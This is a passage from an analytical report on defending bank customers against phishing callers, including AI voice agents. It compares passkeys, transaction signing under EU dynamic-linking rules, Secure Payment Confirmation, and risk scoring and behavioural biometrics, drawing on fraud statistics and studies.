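Temoshok and colleagues rank channel binding higher because it still works when an impostor holds a certificate for the genuine site. A certificate is the file that lets a browser confirm it has reached bank.example. If a certificate company mistakenly issued one to a criminal who could also divert the customer's traffic, the browser would accept the criminal's site as bank.example. The client data would contain the right address, and a relayed signature would pass every check of the name.

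With channel binding, the same relay would involve two encrypted connections, one from the customer to the criminal and one from the criminal to the bank, each with its own identifier. The customer's device would sign the identifier of the first connection, and the bank would reject the sign-in because that identifier would not match the one for its own connection.

FIDO's designers could once add this protection through Token Binding, but most major browser makers withdrew support for it. The FIDO Alliance complained at the time that this shut its keys out of NIST's top assurance level. NIST's 2025 guidelines remove that obstacle by accepting either kind of binding as phishing-resistant.

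Channel binding makes little difference against callers. Someone who rings bank customers rarely has both a fraudulent certificate and control over the customers' network traffic, and can't get either by persuading a customer. Channel binding is worth the trouble mainly for organisations that expect attackers with much greater resources.

### Signing in on a laptop with a phone

People often keep a passkey on their phone and want to sign in on another computer. The computer shows a QR code, the user scans it with the phone, and the phone signs. Name binding does not protect against a caller who opens the real bank's site on their own laptop and gets the victim to scan the QR code it shows. The origin in the client data would be correct because the laptop really would be visiting bank.example.

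A proximity check closes this gap. The QR code contains the material for setting up an encryption key and identifies the internet relay service the two devices will communicate through. The phone also broadcasts a short Bluetooth message with the rest of the information needed to open the connection, so a computer that doesn't receive the message can't complete the process.

NIST requires a wireless technology with a range of no more than 240 metres, which it chose as the longest distance to expect from Bluetooth. That limit is loose enough to include a neighbour or someone parked in the street, but it excludes a call centre in another country and an AI agent that exists only as software on a server, with no radio near the victim.

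Once a phone and computer have completed the process, NIST allows them to remember the connection and reuse it without a new QR code, but requires a way for users to delete it (Temoshok et al.). The check therefore protects only the first connection, and a user who has linked a phone to an untrusted computer should remove the link.

### Synced keys and keys that stay on one device

A device-bound passkey never leaves the hardware that created it. A synced passkey is copied between a person's devices through a service such as Google's or Apple's password manager, so losing one phone does not mean losing the key. W3C's examples use synced passkeys for consumers and device-bound passkeys for staff. In the workplace example, the employer posts a new employee a security key with a passkey already on it and sends a temporary PIN separately.

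Device-bound and synced keys sign the same data and protect equally well against lookalike sites. A caller can't get a customer to read out either one. They differ in how an attacker might obtain the private key. NIST counts a key as non-exportable only if protected hardware generates, stores and uses it where ordinary software can't reach it. Synced keys don't meet that requirement by design, and NIST excludes them from its top assurance level.

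Someone who loses a device with a device-bound key must use another key or go through account recovery, which a caller can try to exploit. Synced keys reduce the need for recovery at each service, but they make the syncing account much more valuable to attackers.

Companies have not settled on one type. FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 1,400 people who help decide how staff sign in at organisations with at least 500 employees. Half of the organisations that use passkeys use both types, and most of the rest are split almost evenly between the two. Among those that reported technical barriers, 39% were worried that staff could export synced keys. A bank that must serve everyone with a phone has less freedom to choose. Synced keys are a reasonable default for its customers, because a customer who loses their only key will probably end up talking to the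 help desk.

### Results against real attackers

The best-known measurement is now old. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues (2019) examined more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. They compared the extra checks that Google imposes when a sign-in looks suspicious. Google's summary of the research gave these shares of attacks blocked:

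| Check | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Nobody who relied only on security keys fell for a targeted attack during the study. These users were probably more careful than average, which may explain part of the result. Codes worked nearly as well as keys against bulk phishing, but that was in 2019, when many bulk attackers stole the password without also trying to get the code. Targeted attackers put more work into each victim, and about a quarter of their attempts got past a texted code.

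At the time, Google estimated that only one user in a million faced targeted attacks, and hackers for hire charged about $750 per account. An AI agent that can ask for a code in conversation can give a victim some of the same personal attention for less than a dollar a call. Codes' 76% success rate against targeted attacks is therefore probably a better guide to the coming years than their 96% rate against bulk phishing.

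The clearest case is an attack on Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, described in *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (Prince, Stinson-Diess and Zaman, 2022). On 20 July 2022, at least 76 employees received text messages within a minute, with a link to a copy of the company's sign-in page. Three entered their passwords, which the attackers received at once and tried on the real system. The fake page then asked for a code from an authenticator app.

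Every Cloudflare employee had a security key, and the company's systems accepted no other second factor, so the attackers could not get in. They had everything they needed to break into a company that used codes. Twilio, a communications company whose employees received similar messages that summer, suffered a breach.

This is one company's account of its own success, and the attackers only sent text messages and never talked with their victims. But the employees who fell for the messages did what a persuasive caller would have wanted, and the attack still failed. The voice-phishing group O-UNC-053 uses a kit that is also not built to defeat passkeys.

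Okta's data shows that companies are following slowly. Liu analysed anonymised sign-ins by the employees of Okta's business customers and found that 14.0% used a phishing-resistant method in January 2025, up from 8.6% a year earlier, the 63% rise Okta still advertises. Nearly all of the rise came from FastPass, Okta's own sign-in app, which went from 6.7% to 13.3%. WebAuthn, the method behind passkeys and USB keys, barely moved, from 3% to 3.2%, according to SC Media's *Phishing-resistant authentication is taking off*. Password use fell only from 95.1% to 93.0%.

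SC Media calculated that more than 50% of Okta's users could be using phishing-resistant methods by January 2028 if growth continued at the same rate. The arithmetic is right, since 14% growing by 63% a year reaches about 61% after three years. But the projection assumes that one product's very strong growth will continue for three more years.

Even experts have been slow to give up passwords. Pogorelec (2026), in *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*, reports a survey by Yubico and Okta in which 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys and 43% still used passwords to log in to work.

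### How many people use passkeys

The numbers for consumers are much larger. The FIDO Alliance counts 5 billion passkeys in use, and 75% of the 11,000 adults in its April 2026 survey said they had enabled passkeys on at least some accounts. Amazon reports more than 500 million customers with passkeys, and Google says more than half of its active users in Britain have one (Computer Weekly, 2026). The British government is adding passkeys to GOV.UK One Login, its shared sign-in for public services, which has more than 23 million users (Jadhav, 2026, *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*).

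Most sign-ins still don't use passkeys, even at services that support them. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index* (2025) pooled data from large services that had adopted passkeys early. On average, 93% of their accounts could have had a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of sign-ins used one. Muncaster (2026), in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*, gives more recent figures from the password manager Dashlane, whose users made 2.5 million passkey sign-ins a month. Passkeys accounted for 28% of their logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay. People who install a password manager probably care more about security than most, so the share among the general public may be lower.

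Difficulty of use is not causing passkeys to lose ground. In the data behind the index, the FIDO Alliance found that 93% of passkey sign-in attempts succeeded, against 63% for other methods. The participating services were early adopters with reason to implement passkeys well, which may have inflated the difference, but a 30-point gap is large enough to allow for some bias.

The position is similar at work. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, 68% of organisations had deployed passkeys for staff, were deploying them or were running a trial. Yet in 57%, the most common daily sign-in was still one that a caller could defeat. In 28% it was a password with an app code or push prompt, in 18% a password with a code sent by text or email, and in 11% a password alone. Biometric Update's *Passkey adoption stalls at scale despite strong interest, new study shows* covers a separate study from June, in which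 93% of organisations were at some stage of adopting passkeys and 13% had deployed them at scale.

None of these surveys counted the accounts that accept only a passkey. That number would matter most to a caller, because an account with a text-message fallback still has a code to steal. Cloudflare's keys worked because there was no alternative to them. The number of passkey-only accounts is probably small. Muncaster reports that few companies force users to switch, although LY Corporation has set a deadline of spring 2027 for users of Yahoo Japan.

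### What the guarantee depends on

The protection against relays assumes that the customer's device is free of malicious software, that the browser is trustworthy and that the server performs every required check. A security key can't see the web page and signs whatever client data the browser supplies, so a malicious browser could give the bank's address while showing the customer a different site. Malicious software elsewhere on the computer may be able to use the key or take over the session after login. A caller can ask the computer's owner to install software. The fake page in the Cloudflare attack ended by offering a download of remote-control software.

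Mistakes on the server are easier to miss because sign-in appears to work normally. In *Pass the Passkey*, a study for Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, Olshtein (2026) found relying parties that do not check the user-verified flag, the bit that records whether the authenticator checked a PIN, face or fingerprint. A passkey counts as two factors, the device and the person, only if that check took place. A server that ignores the bit accepts a signature from the device alone, so a bank can wrongly assume that a customer has signed in with two factors.

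The standard's default makes the mistake easy, because a server that doesn't specify whether user verification is "required" or "preferred" gets "preferred". With that setting, an authenticator may return a valid signature with the user-verification bit unset. A service that depends on the PIN or fingerprint has to ask for "required" and reject any response in which the bit is zero. The NCSC attaches the same condition when it describes passkeys as multi-factor.

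A missing check of the user-verified bit helps someone who has stolen an unlocked phone or put malicious software on a computer that can use the key. It does not by itself help a caller, who still lacks the device. Olshtein's attacks began with such software and targeted Google's system for syncing passkeys to desktop computers. The software could sign in without any action by the user, and could also extract all the private keys the system had synced. An attacker with a copy of a private key can sign anything, including data with the user-verified bit set, so checking the bit would not stop that attack. Hardware that never releases the key would prevent the copying, although software on the same computer could still try to use the key while the hardware was connected.

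## The case for signing each transaction

A secure sign-in proves who started the session, but not who sends each later order. Someone who steals the session token or controls the customer's computer can send payments that look like the customer's own. Payment regulators therefore want a second proof for each payment. In transaction signing, the customer approves each action with a code or signature computed from its details, such as the amount and the payee.

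EU law already requires a customer's approval of a remote payment to be tied to one amount and one payee. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) bases this rule on the higher risk of fraud in remote payments. Signing also helps banks in disputes, because a signature over the payment details is evidence of what the customer approved.

The main benefit of signing each transaction against an AI caller is that a thief gains less from each deceived customer. In the bank transfer that Fang and colleagues' agent completed, one code was enough to send the money. A bank that required signing would have asked the customer to approve a payment of a stated amount to a stranger. The thief would have needed another approval for a second payment.

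### How a payment is signed

The calculation resembles the one in an authenticator app, with different inputs. The customer's device and the bank share a secret key, K. The bank issues a fresh value, or challenge, for the order it has received, and the device computes:

code = last six digits of Truncate(HMAC(K, challenge || amount || payee))

The bank does the same calculation over the order it is about to carry out. If the codes match, it pays. Newer systems replace the shared secret with a private key on the device:

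signature = Sign(private key, challenge || amount || payee)

The bank checks the signature with the device's public key. The signature is better evidence in a dispute than a code made from a shared secret, because only the device can make the signature, while the bank could have produced the code too.

Suppose a customer wants to pay a plumber €480 into an account ending 7731. An attacker has placed a fake page between the customer and the bank to redirect the money to an account ending 2094. The numbers in this example are invented.

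| | No attack | Payee changed behind the customer's back | Payee changed before the customer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the bank holds | €480 to 7731 | €480 to 2094 | €480 to 2094 |
| Details on the customer's device | €480 to 7731 | €480 to 7731 | €480 to 2094 |
| Code from the device | 604218 | 604218 | 937405 |
| Code the bank computes | 604218 | 937405 | 937405 |
| Result | Bank pays | Bank refuses | Bank pays if the customer approves |

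In the middle column, the attacker promptly relays a real approval from the right customer, and the bank still refuses it. An ordinary app code would have worked. Here the attack can succeed only if the relayed code happens to match the one the bank expects, a one-in-a-million chance. EU rules allow at most five failed attempts in a row before the bank blocks the process, so an attacker who makes all five guesses succeeds about once in 200,000 times.

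The challenge stops attackers from reusing a code. Without it, two payments of €480 to the same plumber would have the same code, and anyone who saw the first code could use it to repeat the payment.

The right-hand column shows the difficult case. The attacker's order reaches the customer's device unaltered and the device signs it correctly, so the calculation gives the bank no reason to reject it. The customer has to notice that 2094 does not belong to the plumber.

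### The forms in use

Banks use several kinds of transaction signing, which differ in what the customer sees and what a caller could ask the customer to read out.

| Form | What the customer sees | What they could read out |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | Amount and payee, if the bank includes them | The code |
| Card reader with typed digits | The digits they have just typed | The code |
| Reader that scans an image | Amount and payee on the reader's screen | The code |
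| Approval in the bank's app | Amount and payee in the app | No code; they tap to approve |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | Amount, payee and card in a browser window | No code; they use a fingerprint or PIN |

A text message needs no extra equipment, and a good one names the payment before it gives the code, but it travels over a network that the bank doesn't control. A company asked the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the EU's technical rules for payments, whether such messages could comply, pointing out that the text-message standard does not protect their content. The EBA replied in *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking* that a text can still prove possession of the phone, but that a bank should take all necessary measures to protect any payment details or authentication code it includes. The answer does not explain how a bank could do that on someone else's network.

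Under the same answer, a bank has no duty to protect a text message's content if the message contains neither payment details nor the final authentication code, only a password used to generate that code. The bank can then show the amount and payee elsewhere, perhaps on its web page, and text the customer only a number. That is the worst arrangement for a customer who is talking to a thief, because nothing in the message contradicts the thief's story.

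With a typed-digit reader, the customer inserts a bank card, enters a PIN and types numbers from the payment, such as part of the payee's account number and the amount. The reader has no internet connection, so a thief can't tamper with it remotely. But it doesn't show what the digits mean, so a customer who believes they are typing a reference number can't see from the reader that it is an account number.

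Image readers fix this. The reader's camera scans a coloured pattern or QR code on the bank's page, and the reader's own screen shows the amount and payee above an authentication code. The customer types only that code. The drawback is that the bank has to supply a separate device and the customer has to find it.

Customers can approve a payment in the bank's app without a card reader. The bank sends the order to the customer's phone, the app shows it, and a fingerprint or PIN releases a signature from a key that the app created during setup. The customer has no code to reveal, but this matters less than it does at sign-in. A thief who has already entered a payment in the customer's account only needs the customer to approve it, and the phone does not have to be near the thief's computer.

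### Secure Payment Confirmation

The most recent form extends the WebAuthn standard behind passkeys. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) covers payments in a web browser, chiefly purchases from online shops:

1. The shopper enters card details at merchant.example. The shop asks the bank that issued the card to verify the shopper, and the bank returns a challenge and a list of the keys it holds for that customer.
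2. The shop's page passes these to the browser, along with the payee and the amount.
3. The browser shows the payment in its own window, which the page cannot alter.
4. If the shopper agrees, the browser writes the displayed details into the client data, the record that a passkey signs. The device checks a fingerprint or PIN and signs.
5. The shop forwards the result to the bank, which verifies the signature and compares each detail with the payment it expects.

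A bank could do something similar with an ordinary passkey by putting the payment details in the challenge. W3C objects that the challenge is meant to stop replays, that every bank would invent its own format, and that the browser would not have to show the customer the details. The last objection is the strongest, since regulators may want evidence that the customer saw the details.

To let a shop request the bank's key, the browser has to skip the address check that defeats a relay at sign-in, so the bank must instead check that the signed data contains the address of the page it expected. The bank must also have agreed, when it created the key, to let other sites request it.

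The shop supplies the details that the browser displays, so a dishonest shop could tell the bank that a purchase costs $100 and have the browser show $1. The customer would then sign for $1, and the bank should refuse the payment because the amounts don't match. W3C notes that this improves on ordinary online payments, where the bank has to trust the shop to show the right amount and learns of a false amount when the customer reads a statement.

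Banks can also get the checks wrong. Data signed for a payment has the type "payment.get", and a sign-in server that checks only the signature might accept it as a login. The specification's remedies are to check every field and, for extra safety, to keep payment keys separate from sign-in keys.

Synced passkeys may not satisfy a regulator who wants proof that the customer has one particular device. The draft therefore lets the browser create an additional key that stays on a single device and signs the same payment details. The bank must verify both signatures, because the additional key supplements the passkey.

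The July 2026 version of Secure Payment Confirmation is still a draft, although W3C had set August 2023 as the earliest date for its next stage. To advance, the working group must show that two independent browsers implement it compatibly. The card networks check online purchases through a system called 3-D Secure. Version 2.3.1 of that system supports Secure Payment Confirmation, according to a statement by the payment security company Entersekt in a 2023 W3C announcement. Where a browser doesn't support Secure Payment Confirmation, shops are meant to fall back on older methods, including text codes.

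### Which screen shows the details

In every form of transaction signing, the customer approves the order shown on a screen, but the bank acts on the order the device signed. An attacker who controls the screen can make the two differ. In the plumber example, malicious software on the customer's phone could display the account ending in 7731 while the app signed an order to pay the account ending in 2094. The bank would receive a valid signature for an order the customer never saw.

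For this reason the EU regulation requires banks to protect the display as well as the code. They must ensure the confidentiality, authenticity and integrity of the amount, the payee and everything shown to the payer, from when the code is generated until it is used. When one device both places the order and approves it, as a phone usually does, the bank must separate the two processes on the device, detect altered software, and limit the damage if it finds any.

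Separate readers are the safest because they run no other software and a fake page cannot write to their screens. An approval app on a phone is the next safest when the customer places the order on a laptop, since an attacker would have to compromise both machines. A customer who orders and approves on the same phone loses that advantage and depends on the phone's own defences. Secure Payment Confirmation protects against a malicious page but not against a malicious browser.

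An accurate screen is also of little use if the customer can't interpret it. An account number identifies a payee precisely, but few people would recognise their plumber's. A name is easier to read, but if the bank just repeats the name typed into the order, a thief can type "plumber" beside any account. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to offer verification of payee, which compares that name with the account holder's, so the customer sees a name the bank has checked.

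### The EU rule and its exemptions

The EU calls two-factor authentication in payments strong customer authentication (SCA). For remote electronic payments, its rules also require dynamic linking, which has four parts. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both. The code the bank accepts must correspond to the amount and payee the payer agreed to. Any change to either must invalidate the code.

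The European Commission left the choice of technology open, so one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic proofs all qualify if they meet the conditions. When a customer approves a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the list of payees. Britain kept the rule in almost the same words after leaving the EU, in *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*, part of the handbook of its financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority.

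Many payments escape the requirement:

| Exempt payment | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Small remote payment | Up to €30, and either no more than €100 in total or no more than five payments since the last strong authentication |
| Trusted payee | The customer used SCA to put the payee on a list |
| Repeated payment | Same amount and payee; SCA for the first |
| Transfer between a customer's own accounts | Both at the same bank |
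| Low-risk remote payment | The bank's risk analysis finds nothing unusual, its fraud rate is low enough, and the amount is below a set limit |
| Business payment | A dedicated corporate system that the regulator accepts as equally secure |

The list of trusted payees deserves the most caution. A customer deceived once, when adding a payee, has approved every later payment to that account, whatever the amount. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, which the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank compiled from data that banks must submit, puts the fraud rate for transfers to trusted payees at about 0.004% of their value in 2024, against 0.001% for all credit transfers.

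The 2018 rules on dynamic linking still apply, but the law behind them is about to change. On 29 October 2026, EU governments adopted their position on a new Payment Services Regulation and a companion directive by 27 votes to none (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The European Parliament still has to vote, and the chair of its economic committee said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unamended. According to *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, member states would have 21 months to write the directive into national law, so that step would come in late 2028 at the earliest.

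### The retreat from text-message codes

The EU regulates what an authentication code must cover but has not banned sending it by text message. Regulators elsewhere have acted against text-message delivery to differing degrees.

In July 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the country's banking association announced that major retail banks would phase out one-time codes for account login within three months. The change applied to customers who had activated a digital token, an approval function in the bank's app. Because it covered login, it did not by itself tie any approval to a payment.

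The Reserve Bank of India issued new rules in September 2025, effective 1 April 2026. They still allow text-message codes, but for digital payments in which the card is not physically present, at least one of the two factors must be unique to the transaction. This is closer to the European approach, although a code can be unique to a transaction without showing the customer who will receive the money.

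The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates was the strictest of the three. It instructed banks to phase out codes sent by text and email, starting in July 2025 and finishing by March 2026, and banks have moved customers to approval in their apps.

App approval leaves no code to intercept or read out. Any further protection against a caller depends on the wording of the prompt. A prompt to approve a sign-in looks the same whoever started it, but a prompt to send €480 to an unfamiliar name gives the customer a reason to stop.

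### Fraud rates with and without strong authentication

The EBA and ECB data cover 2022 to 2024 and come from payment companies across the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Fraud totalled €4.2 billion in 2024, which was up 17% from 2023 and equal to about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion and cards for €1.3 billion.

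Strong customer authentication (SCA) is associated with less card fraud. In 2024, card payments within the EEA made without SCA had twice the fraud rate of those made with it, by value and by number. When the company handling the shop's payment was outside the EEA, the rate without SCA was three times as high by value and four times as high by number. The overall card fraud rate for payments to recipients outside the EEA, where the law does not require SCA, was 17 times the domestic rate.

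The factor of 17 overstates what authentication achieves. Fraud rates are higher for cross-border payments even when both countries apply the EU rules, so distance and weaker cooperation between payment companies explain part of the gap. The twofold difference inside the EEA is a fairer measure, and it may be too low, because banks are supposed to waive SCA only for safer payments. But they don't always judge that well. Remote card payments that banks exempted after a risk analysis had a fraud rate of 0.08% to 0.09% in 2024, about the same as the 0.091% for all remote card payments.

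Among credit transfers, by contrast, there was more fraud in payments that had SCA than in those without. The EBA and ECB attribute this to the kinds of payment made without SCA, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts and payments through secure corporate systems, which give thieves little opportunity. Their explanation is convincing, since fraud on the corporate systems was only about 0.0001% of value. It also means the figures for transfers can't show whether SCA helps.

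None of these comparisons isolates the effect of transaction signing. They compare payments with strong authentication to payments without it, and the first group includes card payments made with a PIN at a shop till. The figures also begin in 2022, after the requirement took effect, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison.

Banks distinguish fraudulent payments that the fraudster ordered from those that the fraudster manipulated the customer into making. If a fraudster talks a customer out of a code and then enters the payment, that payment belongs in the first group. The first group's share of the value of credit transfer fraud fell from 41% in the first half of 2022 to 23% in the second half of 2024, while the share from manipulated customers rose from 57% to 76%.

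A falling share need not mean less money stolen, since the total grew. But the amounts can be worked out from the annual figures. Manipulation accounted for 65% of roughly €2.0 billion in 2023 and 74% of €2.5 billion in 2024:

fraud other than manipulation, 2023: 0.35 × €2.03 billion = €0.71 billion

fraud other than manipulation, 2024: 0.26 × €2.51 billion = €0.65 billion

Transfer fraud of the kind that strong authentication is meant to prevent fell by about 8% in a year when transfer fraud as a whole grew by 24%. Fraud that manipulates the payer grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.9 billion. EBA (2025) concluded in the accompanying press release that strong authentication still works against the frauds it was designed for, but that the manipulation of payers will need additional measures. That is a reasonable reading of the figures, though they show only one year's fall.

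Stolen card details accounted for 56% of the value of remote card fraud in 2024, while manipulation of the payer accounted for about 9%. Thieves can still find card payments that need no approval, so they have less reason to talk to the cardholder.

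## The case for behavioural and contextual signals

Origin-bound keys and signed transactions need the customer to do something, such as touch a sensor or read a payee's name. Behavioural and contextual signals are evidence about how, where and on what device someone acts. A bank's software collects them in the background, without the customer's help, and turns them into a risk score. The customer never sees these signals, so a caller can't ask for them.

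Using such signals at sign-in is called risk-based authentication. *SoK* (2024), a survey of research on web sign-in, describes it as protection that "does not require any information from the user". In the relayed sign-in at 01:58, the code was correct, but it came from the caller's browser on the caller's network. A bank that compared the browser and network with the customer's history would have had reason to doubt the code.

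Signals also protect people who never set up anything stronger than a password. In 2021, only 2.5% of Twitter's users and about 4% of Facebook's had turned on two-factor authentication, according to earlier research cited in *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022).

Bank fraud teams also value behavioural and contextual signals, which keep working after sign-in. ABA Banking Journal, the American Bankers Association's magazine, describes watching sessions for high-risk actions, such as a large payment or a change to sign-in settings, and asking for another check if the bank already doubts the user's identity.

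### What the software watches

| Kind of signal | Examples | What looks suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Device and network | Browser, operating system, language settings, internet provider | The customer has never used them |
| Habit and location | Country, time of day, speed of moving through the site | They don't fit the customer's routine |
| Typing and pointer movement | How long each key stays down, the gap between keys, the shape of a swipe | They differ from a stored pattern |
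| Circumstances of the action | New payee, recent account change, remote-access software, phone call in progress | They resemble known frauds |

The first three kinds of signal mostly show whether somebody else is using the account. The circumstances of an action can look suspicious even when the real customer is at the keyboard, which matters when a caller is telling that customer what to do.

Wiefling and colleagues also tested a signal that is hard to fake, the time a message takes to travel from the server to the browser and back. A thief abroad can use a relay service to appear to be in the customer's country, but the extra distance still adds delay. To imitate the right delay, the thief would need a device near the customer.

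EU law is about to require this kind of monitoring. Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*, a law firm's summary of the planned regulation, says payment companies will have to monitor transactions based on risk and behaviour. Binar's *PSD3 PSR end of PSD2 era*, a consultancy's summary, lists unfamiliar devices, remote-access tools, a phone call during the session and typing patterns among the signals banks will have to consider.

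### How signals become a score

Companies seldom explain how they calculate risk. Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2020), in *Is This Really You?*, blamed this secrecy for the shortage of research on the subject. The best-known published method dates from 2016, and observations of Google, Amazon and LinkedIn suggest that they have used something similar. For each signal, it compares how common a value is among all logins with how common it is in the customer's own:

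score = (share of all logins with this browser / share of the customer's logins with it) × (the same for the network) × … × (share of attacks aimed at this customer / customer's share of all logins)

In this invented example, a customer and a thief who has the right password sign in to the same account:

| | Customer's usual login | Thief's login |
|---|---|---|
| Browser's share of all logins | 5% | 30% |
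| Browser's share of the customer's logins | 90% | 2% |
| Browser fraction | 0.05 / 0.90 = 0.056 | 0.30 / 0.02 = 15 |
| Network's share of all logins | 20% | 4% |
| Network's share of the customer's logins | 80% | 2% |
| Network fraction | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 | 0.04 / 0.02 = 2 |
| Product | 0.014 | 30 |

The last fraction in the formula is the same for both, so the thief's score is more than 2,000 times the customer's. An unusual browser that the customer nearly always uses counts strongly in the customer's favour, because few other people use it.

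### What the score triggers

The bank sets score thresholds. It lets users with low scores in without further steps, requires an extra check for middling scores, and can block attempts with high scores. If the threshold for an extra check is too low, every customer faces one at every login, as with ordinary two-factor authentication, and if it is too high, every thief with a password gets in.

If a service suspects fraud during a session, Temoshok and colleagues advise it to make the user authenticate again, end the session or alert its support staff. NIST doesn't require services to monitor sessions for fraud, but those that do must assess the risk to their customers' privacy.

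The extra check that a risk score triggers matters as much as the score itself. *SoK* found that services most often ask the user to verify an email address. If they do this by sending a code, a caller can ask the customer for it. Even when a bank correctly spots a suspicious login, the outcome may then depend on the deceived customer. In Google's 2019 data, texted codes used as an extra check stopped fewer targeted attacks than security keys did. Signals are therefore most useful when they trigger a check that gives the customer nothing to read out.

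### Results on real logins

The first long-term test on a large online service used 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users of Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company, between February 2020 and February 2021. Two of the four researchers worked for Telenor. Wiefling and colleagues replayed the genuine logins in order, calculated a score for each, and counted how often the system would have interrupted an honest user. They also simulated attackers who had the right password and signed in from anywhere in the world, from the victim's country, or from the victim's country with a browser the victim was likely to use.

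The table shows how many logins a typical user with twelve past logins could make for each extra check:

| Share of attacks stopped | Attacker anywhere | Attacker in the right country | Attacker with the right country and a likely browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | No checks | 12 | 12 |

These are good results, considering that every simulated attacker had the password. *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021), an earlier study of a service with only 780 users, also found that honest users seldom faced a check even when the system stopped over 99% of targeted attacks.

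The system did less well against real thieves. Telenor's security team had identified 87 successful account takeovers, and the researchers replayed those too. The system could catch 68 of them (78%) while interrupting a typical user at every sixth login. It had to interrupt users at more than half of their logins to catch 72 takeovers, and at every login to catch 78. Takeovers that the security team never noticed aren't in the sample and were probably harder to spot, so the 78% catch rate may be too optimistic.

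Most thieves were less careful. About 97% of the attacks that the researchers identified came from another country, and simple location checks would stop many of those. But an attacker who talks to victims one at a time has more reason to prepare, so the 87 takeovers are the better comparison.

The system also needs enough past logins to compare with. Against the third type of simulated attacker, it needed eight past logins to stop 99.5% of attacks while interrupting a typical user on fewer than half of their logins. The average Telenor user logged in only 3.8 times in the year. People who signed in weekly or less often faced a check almost every time at strict settings, because their browser or network had often changed since the last visit. The formula worsens this by giving higher scores to people who account for a smaller share of logins.

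### False matches and equal error rates

Behavioural biometrics recognise people by how they type, swipe or move a mouse. The system can accept an impostor (a false match) or reject the genuine user (a false non-match). Requiring a closer match reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

Researchers usually compare systems by their equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal. *Machine Learning-Based Analysis of Free-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2021) points out that a bank would not choose that threshold, because it would want very few false matches even if that meant rejecting more customers. NIST requires any biometric used for authentication to have a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better, and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%.

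Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, measured how far typing falls short of that. They asked 85 people to type the same 40 passwords once a week for eight weeks, four times each per session. Four kinds of software then tried to recognise each person by rhythm alone:

| Software | Equal error rate, same week | Equal error rate, seven weeks later | Genuine attempts rejected at a 1% false match rate |
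|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer neural network | 14.6% | 25.5% | 86.4% |
| Gradient-boosted classifier | 17.2% | 27.0% | 79.7% |
| Simple distance measure | 21.0% | 33.1% | 91.5% |
| Recurrent neural network | 27.2% | 37.1% | 95.2% |

The last column combines all the gaps between sessions. Even at a false match rate a hundred times NIST's limit, the best program rejected the genuine user about 80% of the time. Error also rose by about 1.7 percentage points a week as the stored typing patterns went out of date, so a bank would have to keep updating them.

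The passwords had only 6 to 12 characters, and Parkinson and colleagues trained their neural networks on one consumer graphics card, using data from far fewer people than such models normally need. Longer samples work better. In *Fast Free-text Authentication via Instance-based Keystroke Dynamics*, Ayotte, Banavar and colleagues (2020) achieved an equal error rate of 9.7% with 100 pairs of keystrokes and 7.8% with 200. The 2021 study's best result on free text was 3.9%. But 200 pairs is around 40 words, much more than someone types to sign in to a bank and send one payment.

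Published figures for touchscreens need similar caution. For *FETA*, Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues (2022) collected nearly 1.2 million strokes from 515 people. They also reviewed 30 earlier studies and found at least one flaw in the design or reporting of each. In 80% of those studies, the software was trained on data from the same people who later played the attackers, which a real bank could not do. They also showed that several common design choices together changed the equal error rate by 8.9 percentage points. One of those choices, mixing phone models, is unrealistic if the attacker is a thief holding the victim's phone, but realistic if the attacker is remote and could be using any phone.

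Complete systems have these problems too. *A Systematic Review of Context- and Behavior-Aware Adaptive Authentication in Mobile Environments* (2025) covered 41 studies and found that false positives affected 38% of the systems, while few could adjust as users' behaviour changed.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms, because fraud is rare. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions:

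real alarms = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

share of alarms that are real = 90 / 10,089 = 0.9%

The bank gets about 10,000 alarms, with 111 false alarms for every real one. The assumed fraud rate is realistic. EBA and ECB data put fraud at about 0.002% to 0.003% of credit transfers and 0.014% to 0.016% of card payments by number of transactions, or roughly 25 and 150 per million. At those rates, the same detector would raise about 444 false alarms for each real one on transfers and 74 on cards.

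Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on what the bank does with an alarm. If it blocked every flagged session, it would turn away 111 honest customers for each thief it stopped. If staff spent five minutes phoning each customer, each fraud caught would take more than nine hours of work, which only a large payment could justify. An automatic check that takes ten seconds would take honest customers about 18 minutes in total per fraud caught, and each would face it only once in a hundred sessions. The false alarms are therefore a good reason not to refuse payments on a score alone, but scores can still be useful for deciding when to run a further check.

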